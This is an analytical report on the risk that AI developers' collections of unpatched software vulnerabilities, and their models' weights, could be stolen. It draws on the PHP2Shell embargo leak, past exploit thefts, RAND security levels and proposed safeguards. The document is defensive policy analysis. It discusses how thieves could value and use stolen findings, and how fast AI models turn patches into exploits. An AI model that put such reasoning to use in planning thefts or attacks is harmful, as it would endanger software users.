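| 16 October | Chainguard, a software distributor, finds the flaw itself after a hint |
| 17 October | Date of the earliest attack attempts that Amazon later identified |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start to circulate online |
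| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed software early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited |

Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says the fix touched 390 files, nearly twice the number Pearlman gives. The PHP project publishes only source code, its security engineer Volker Dusch told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Most users get PHP from Linux distributors, hosting companies or ready-made software packages, and these suppliers all needed the patch in advance. Cloudflare and similar firms also needed details so they could block attacks on websites whose owners were slow to update.

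By the end close to 100 vendors were taking part, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board.

### How the news got out

The vendors had agreed to say nothing until Thursday 22 October. Two days before that, several people gave parts of the secret away:

- A user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' catalogue numbers. He later apologised and said he had not known about any agreement to wait, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
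- Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's work on exploits.
- The security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, while acknowledging that everyone was supposed to wait.

PHP brought the release forward by a day. It could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. Its public notice on 20 October warned of two critical flaws without describing them (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The team reserved the right to release even sooner if details came out.

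Chainguard published fixed software more than six hours before the agreed time, so anyone could compare the old and new versions to learn about the flaw while most users still had no fix to install. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that several security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team.

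Adermann seems to be right about the exploits, since nobody has documented a successful attack from before the release. Barnes adds that someone is always probing, so probing can't justify breaking an agreement. Six hours of protection for Chainguard's users was a small gain compared with the risk to everyone else.

Lorenc's other argument is stronger. He said that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and that the company found the same flaw that night with a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. Lorenc had an interest in making the discovery sound easy. If he is right, though, anyone with a similar model who heard the rumour could have found the flaw from the product's name alone. Madhavapeddy had reported much the same experience with his AI agents.

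*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) cites Amazon's evidence that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, three days before the public leak. Somebody may have passed on details from inside the group, or an attacker may have found the flaw independently. The public evidence doesn't show which, but in either case the flaw was probably no longer secret by the time anyone posted about it.

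### The emergency and the attacks

Many website owners did not wait for the patch. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on 21 October. Banks in Japan did the same, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. These shutdowns were part of the harm caused by the leak, although some would probably have happened after an orderly announcement too.

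People learned from the leak how serious the flaws were but got poor advice. Daubois, who works on PHP's security team, found that the most widely repeated advice was to turn off a setting that affected only one of the two flaws. None of the early articles he read included the temporary measure that PHP's own notice listed first for the other flaw. Supposed exploits also spread on social media. Dusch checked several and found that they worked only on a specially altered copy of PHP.

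Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites dozens of experts who said a day later that they also knew of no successful attacks. The security company Sophos reported one but later withdrew the report. Some of the attempts came from criminals trying to add web servers to networks of hijacked machines.

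Better evidence of working exploits arrived the following week. On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reports that CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to address them, and quotes Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, calling the listing by far the best confirmation so far. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 exploitation attempts on the firm's decoy computers by 28 October. Two succeeded, both from the same address and on machines the firm had deliberately left vulnerable.

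The most serious claim, reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), is that attackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected with the US government. This needs confirmation from a second source. If it is true, the worst damage came from a few targeted break-ins, since the mass attacks that many people feared had still not appeared when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

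The outcome was much milder than WannaCry partly because attackers had less to work with. The PHP leak consisted of catalogue numbers, screenshots and a video, not a finished exploit like EternalBlue. The flaws were also hard to exploit reliably, and the patch came out about 23 hours after the numbers began to circulate. If a thief had stolen Calif's working exploit on 11 August and kept it secret, they could have used it for 71 days before any user could install a fix.

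It may stay useful on neglected servers for years. Greig's first article cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 openly showed a version the project no longer supports. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The address counts measure how widely people use PHP, but nobody has tested how many of those servers an attacker could break into.

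In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Anyone who still had the original reports could have used them to look for what the developers had missed.

### What developers promise to protect

AI developers' public security commitments mostly cover model weights. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at Rand. They identified 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker a company at that level could usually stop.

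| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
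| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Rand's researchers thought no company could reach SL5 without help from a government's national security agencies. They recommended keeping copies of the weights on a small number of controlled systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats.

The known incidents involved attackers at different levels of this scale. The Discord group had few resources, though a contractor's employee helped it. Ding is the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, and the hackers who reportedly spent nearly two years inside F5 would belong at SL4. No known incident at an AI developer has clearly involved an attacker of that strength, which may mean that none has succeeded or that nobody has caught one.

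Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Rand's levels, recommending SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also from 2025, requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" capability threshold. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025 under its ASL-3 standard. Two people must authorise access to the weights, for example, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic designed the standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded the most sophisticated states and insiders from its scope.

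These are the companies' own promises, and outsiders can verify little of what they do. Some of the controls also don't work for vulnerability findings. Limiting how fast data can leave works for weights because the files are enormous, but thousands of bug reports can fit on a thumb drive. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped the Discord group, which used Mythos through a vendor without copying it.

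No published security standard appears to list an AI developer's vulnerability findings as a separate asset. Neither Rand's report nor the three companies' frameworks set a security level for them. Under ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, the international standards for handling bug reports, software makers should keep sensitive details confidential, but the standards do not specify which attackers a company should be able to resist. OpenAI's disclosure policy comes closer, since it restricts who can read the mailing list for outgoing reports. The nearest precedent is the CIA inquiry's Recommendation A5, which called for stricter rules for zero-day exploits than for other secrets.

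## Whether AI developers are comparable targets, and which safeguards would matter

Vulnerability findings need their own security standard only if thieves would want them about as much as the stockpiles they have already stolen. The table compares four kinds of holder, using the best-documented examples of each.

| | Intelligence agency (NSA, CIA) | Exploit vendor (Hacking Team, Trenchant) | Defender's bug tracker (Mozilla) | AI developer (Anthropic) |
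|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaws held | Unknown | Six in Hacking Team's archive; Trenchant unknown | Ten severe ones that the intruder read; total unknown | 4,458 reported findings with no known patch; total unknown |
| Share with working exploits | Unknown, probably high | Nearly all | Unknown, probably low | Unknown |
| Expected lifetime | Half last at least five years, if BUSBY's collection is typical | From weeks to 18 months at Hacking Team | Usually under 36 days, at most 335 | Unknown; over 90 days for some |
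| People and partners with access | About 200 on the CIA's network; NSA unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Staff unknown; six review firms and 680 projects have parts |
| Chance of noticing a theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ability to get flaws fixed afterwards | Can tell the makers, but loses its own use of the flaws | Can tell the makers, but loses its product | High, because it controls the code | Can report at once, but depends on the maintainers |

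Anthropic holds records of far more flaws than the others, and more outsiders have copies. An agency's or vendor's exploit is usually worth much more than a single finding, because it works and nobody is trying to fix the flaw. The chance of noticing a theft is unknown for all four. The known delays in noticing a theft, such as the two and a half years at Trenchant, come only from thefts that somebody eventually discovered.

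### Why a thief might want the findings

The findings cover an unusually wide range of software, whereas Hacking Team's leaked exploits mostly attacked Flash and Windows. Anthropic has already published flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, the web server nginx, the PostgreSQL database, the encryption library OpenSSL and the antivirus program ClamAV, among others. Published flaws are of little use to a thief, but the unpublished ones probably cover a similar range. A spy who stole them would have a good chance of finding a flaw in software that a particular target runs.

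Several people argued in 2026 that collecting unfixed flaws in one place attracts thieves, though they were discussing Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, not AI developers. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), by Leah Siskind and Nidhi Ummettala, predicts that Gold Eagle will become "a high-value cyber target". Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that such a collection is "a juicy target" because a hacker can break into one database instead of attacking more than a thousand software projects separately. Her reasoning applies equally to Anthropic, which has reports on hundreds of projects and tens of thousands of candidate flaws that no maintainer has seen.

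Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* goes further and calls a channel full of undisclosed exploits "the single most valuable target in the ecosystem". Chainguard has a commercial interest in this view, because it runs a private clearinghouse called Athena and argues that only a well-funded operator can protect one.

Clearinghouses also increase the number of copies. Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, names 14 companies that belong to Athena, including banks, Cisco and the accounting firm PwC. Members send in findings, many of them from Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, and choose how widely to share each one. The same flaw can therefore be on record at an AI developer, one of its partners, a review firm, a clearinghouse and the software's maintainers. A thief who wants only that flaw can go after the worst-protected copy, but stealing the whole collection still requires breaking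 into the developer.

The collections are growing quickly. By October 2026, Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). May's total of more than 10,000 counted only high- and critical-severity flaws, so the two figures do not measure growth precisely. Glasswing's partners presumably hold most of these records and have fixed many of the flaws. Still, there is no public evidence that any theft from an agency or exploit vendor involved even a hundredth of the 129,000.

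A foreign intelligence service could also use the list to learn which flaws defenders already know about, which it could not find out by searching for flaws itself. It could compare the list with its own stockpile, use the zero-days that software makers are about to patch, and save the rest. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post, asks whether states will use up their exploits before AI makes them worthless. With a stolen list, they could decide this for each flaw. China would be well placed to do so because, according to IAPS, it already has a system that passes newly found flaws to the state, which either reports them or keeps them for attacks.

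Anthropic may also be a political target. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* repeats a TechTimes report that about six of the company's engineers work inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for the agency's operations. If this is true, foreign intelligence services and activists like Phineas Fisher have another reason to attack Anthropic.

### Why the findings might disappoint

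Chainguard itself gives the best answer to fears about large collections, describing a clearinghouse as "a flow, not a vault", in which findings arrive, get fixed and leave. An agency, by contrast, keeps its exploits until it needs them. A thief who broke into a clearinghouse would get only the flaws still waiting there, so the risk depends more on how long each finding stays than on how many pass through.

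This is a good argument if repair keeps up with discovery. Chainguard says that if its own pool is growing, it is failing. By that test, the system for handling Anthropic's findings is failing, since the number of reported findings without a known patch roughly tripled between May and November. It is unclear whether Athena passes, because Chainguard does not say how many findings are waiting. At Athena's launch in June, Chainguard said it had processed more than 20,000 findings and shipped over 2,000 patches, and three weeks later the number of findings processed was above 40,000, Saini reports. Some of those findings were probably duplicates or already fixed in newer versions.

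Reporting a flaw removes it from the pool of exploitable flaws only if the vendor fixes it. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, who wrote *Nobody But Us* and now advises Anthropic, compared Glasswing to a private version of the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The comparison is imperfect because the government uses its process to decide whether to report a flaw at all, whereas Anthropic plans to report flaws and must decide when and to whom. But Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, pointed out a weakness they share, which is that a vendor may be warned about a flaw and not hurry to fix it.

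Another objection is that many findings have no working exploit. Mogull (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* that Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely, because the kernel's other protections held. Its only successful exploits gave more control to someone who already had access to the computer. Such flaws would not give a thief another remote exploit like EternalBlue.

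Some software is less well protected than the Linux kernel, however, and exploits are getting easier to write. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos recently published patches and had it work out how to attack machines that hadn't installed them. Mythos wrote eight exploits for 21 Windows kernel flaws, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, and eight more from 18 Firefox patches, an overall success rate of about 41%.

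The rate may well be lower for Anthropic's open-source findings, because some are in code that attackers can hardly reach. But even at a tenth of that rate, the at least 1,233 unpatched flaws that outside firms have reviewed would yield about 50 working exploits. To write them, a thief would need a model as good as Mythos or a team of skilled people.

The forum post raises a different doubt, that AI may not find the same kinds of flaws as the most valuable zero-days found by people. The PHP flaws are evidence that some AI-assisted discoveries matter a great deal. But Anthropic's public figures cover only open-source projects, while brokers pay the most for ways into phones. An agency's stockpile is probably still a better target than an AI developer's for a thief who wants to get into a few well-defended devices.

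### Stealing the model, or using another one

A thief who broke into an AI developer might skip its list of vulnerabilities and take the model, which could keep finding flaws after software makers had fixed every one on the list. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers' security at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which is too low to stop the most capable states. If that is right, a determined state might be able to steal either the list or the model.

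ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned hacking Anthropic's servers as one way that Mythos's abilities could spread. Buchanan answered that training such a model takes a great deal of computing power. That is a good reason to expect few states to build their own soon, but a thief who copied the weights would not have to train anything, though running the model would still require expensive hardware.

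Stolen weights are mainly useful to states and large companies, whereas a criminal gang could use a stolen exploit the same day. A state would probably value the weights more, but it could try to steal both. Vulnerability findings are also easier to steal unnoticed because the files are much smaller.

Attackers might be able to get comparable bug-finding abilities without breaking into an AI developer. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) saw no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique and noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. This is limited evidence that the smaller models could have found the flaws first, because a flaw is easier to find when people already know it exists. But rivals have been catching up, and IAPS estimated in April 2026 that Chinese developers could match Mythos by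 November or sooner. The Next Web reports that they are also copying American models' bug-finding abilities by training on those models' outputs.

Saving time is a better reason to steal a ready-made list of flaws than saving the cost of a search, which is the reason usually given. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 per flaw. At that price, finding another 4,458 flaws would cost around $5.7 million, which a state can easily afford. But outside experts have already checked thousands of the findings on the list, and a thief who wants to attack this week can start with those.

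Secrecy is another possible reason to steal a list of flaws. Because Anthropic can monitor Mythos, as Mogull notes, a spy who rented it to look for flaws would leave a record of every target, whereas reading a copied list leaves none. Downloading an open model offers the same secrecy, however. Aspen Digital notes that people can run Kimi K3 without any monitoring by a developer.

Different models tend to find different flaws, so an attacker with an open model could not simply reproduce Anthropic's list. Often the attacker would not need to, because one flaw can be enough to break into a system. As open models improve, the list will probably become less valuable to ordinary attackers but stay valuable to intelligence services that want to know what defenders have found.

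An AI developer's findings currently seem most similar to a very large bug tracker for other people's software. Each flaw is less valuable than an agency's exploit, but the large number of flaws and the slow pace of repair partly make up for that.

### Why the known thefts give no rate

The cases on record cannot show how often thieves rob a stockpile in a given year, because a theft becomes known only if the files appear in public or somebody notices the theft and discloses it.

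Suppose thieves robbed 100 stockpiles, published the contents of ten and kept quiet about the other 90. If the owners or outside researchers discovered and announced one in ten of the silent thefts, the public would know of 19 thefts. More than half of those would be published leaks, even though 90% of the thefts were silent. Published leaks also do the most visible damage, so the known cases give a distorted idea of what a typical theft leads to.

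The known cases also come mostly from the United States and from companies that had some duty to disclose. F5 filed a notice to investors, and a senator released the CIA's inquiry. Chinese and Russian agencies presumably have stockpiles too, and would be unlikely to announce a loss. To calculate a rate of loss, we would need to know how many stockpiles exist and how long their owners had held them, and nobody has published either figure.

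The same problem limits what we can infer from the lack of any known theft from an AI developer. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief has copied a developer's findings since April. If a theft had a 90% chance of coming to light by now, the lack of news would lower that estimate to about 1%. If the chance of discovery were only 20%, the estimate would fall to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the long delays in past cases suggest that the second scenario is more realistic.

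### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a judgement on whether each safeguard would have prevented a past theft or greatly reduced the harm. Much of the NSA column is unknown because nobody has established how the files got out.

| Safeguard | NSA | CIA | Hacking Team | Trenchant | Mozilla | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping exploits apart from reports | Unknown | Likely | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
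| Deleting files after a patch | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Controls on removable media | Unknown | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Logs that an independent person reviews | Unknown | Likely | Possibly | Likely | Likely | Possibly |
| Two-person access | Unknown | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Possibly | Unknown |
| Countermeasures prepared in advance | Likely | Possibly | Possibly | Unknown | Unlikely | Unlikely |
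| Faster disclosure to the software's maker | Likely | Possibly | Likely | Likely | Possibly | Possibly |

Strict controls on removable drives would have made Schulte's and Williams's thefts much harder, because both had to carry files out of a closed network. The controls would not have helped at Mozilla or F5, where the intruders came in over the internet. At an AI developer they would disrupt little work, because few engineers need a thumb drive. They would also prevent less, because staff work on connected computers and regularly send vulnerability reports to outsiders. To stop someone like Linwei Ding, who pasted secrets into a notes program at Google, a developer would also have to restrict copying text, which would slow down everyone who writes reports.

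**Two-person access.** A rule that two people must approve any copying would probably have stopped both insiders, provided it also covered administrators and backups. Applying it every time someone opens a finding would take too much staff time for a developer that already lacks the people to check its findings. A narrower rule covering only large exports would have caught Schulte, who took whole backups, but not Williams, who sold eight items over three years. A reasonable compromise is to require two people for every working exploit and for any bulk copy of reports. The rule would have to apply to automated systems too, because an intruder who controls one could otherwise copy the files without approval.

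**Logging.** Nobody acted on Mozilla's logs for at least a year, and at Trenchant the thief could read the logs himself. Logging's benefit depends on someone outside the team looking for unusual behaviour, and on keeping the records for longer than intruders as patient as those at F5 will wait. Storage costs little, but investigating false alarms takes skilled people away from other work.

A developer could also plant false findings that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. These decoys, known as canaries, alert the developer when someone acts on them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos put unique web addresses and login details into about two million prompts to AI services. Third parties later visited the addresses and used some of the logins, which exposed leaks that Dragos could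 not otherwise have seen. A fake vulnerability is harder to monitor than a fake login, because a thief may study it offline or recognise it as false. However, a fake finding could include a login or web address that triggers an alert. The main risk is that someone sends a decoy to a real maintainer by mistake and wastes their time.

**Separation.** The best evidence for storing exploits separately comes from the CIA, whose better-protected folder of finished tools probably did not reach WikiLeaks. Separation would not have stopped Williams, who had access to everything. It is also awkward for an AI developer, because maintainers and review firms often need a proof-of-concept before they believe a report. And it protects less than it used to, since a thief with a good AI model might turn a detailed report into an exploit within hours.

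Deleting old files would have changed little in past thefts, because the flaws that did the most damage had no patch when they were stolen. It might have reduced the loss at the CIA. An AI developer that deleted its patched findings would protect users who are slow to install fixes, but it would lose material for checking whether a fix is complete. Anthropic also has to keep each file until it publishes the details, so that it can prove they match the hash in its ledger. Copies at review firms and in backups would have to be deleted too.

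**Prepared countermeasures.** FireEye had detection rules for its stolen tools ready within two weeks. If the NSA had published something similar for its backdoor DoublePulsar as soon as it knew of the theft, defenders might have found infections sooner. This would not have helped at Mozilla, because nobody knew there had been a theft. An AI developer could prepare a list of contacts at each software maker and detection rules for its most dangerous findings, since writing rules for thousands of findings would take a lot of work. To keep rules for unpatched flaws from attackers, the developer could share them only with security companies, but that would create more copies to steal.

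**Faster disclosure.** Telling software makers about flaws sooner would probably have helped most in the NSA's case. In August 2016, soon after the first Shadow Brokers release, eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* quoted an argument that the government behind the tools should notify the makers of the affected software. If the NSA had reported the EternalBlue flaw then, users might have had several more months to install a patch. Unlike an agency or an exploit vendor, an AI developer that reports a flaw privately doesn't give up anything it wants to use, but it can send maintainers more reports than they can read.

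Publishing details sooner creates a different risk. In the test that Axios describes, Mythos took 31 minutes to turn the patch into its first demonstration of an attack on Windows. Chainguard says it has turned a public advisory into a working exploit in under an hour. A developer that publishes before most users have installed the fix may therefore help many attackers while trying to protect against one thief. The clearinghouses try to avoid this by sending fixes to members first. Saini objects that organisations able to pay then get protection before everyone else, and that no operator publishes how long the public has to wait.

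A developer could also search for fewer flaws until maintainers catch up. Thieves would then have less to take, and maintainers would have time to fix the flaws they already know about. But attackers with capable models would keep searching and might find some of the remaining flaws first. Limiting the search to projects that have asked for help, as Anthropic's OSS Scanner does, seems a better compromise than stopping.

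None of these measures protects copies held outside the developer. The June executive order (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by 29 July the government had not said what confidentiality rules would apply to the flaws that companies submit. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre handling the reports lacks the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait there for weeks or months, creating a backlog that a thief would want to steal.

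FDD recommends strict access controls, continuous monitoring and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request, even from inside the network. These measures would be more effective against an outsider with one stolen password, like Mozilla's intruder, than against someone like Williams, whose job gave him permission to open the files.

The government could require such protections by law, but RAND warns that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market. That concern applies to the firms that check findings as well as those that build models. Exempting Anthropic's review firms would leave large collections of findings unprotected, but holding them to the same rules as Anthropic might leave fewer firms willing to do the checking.
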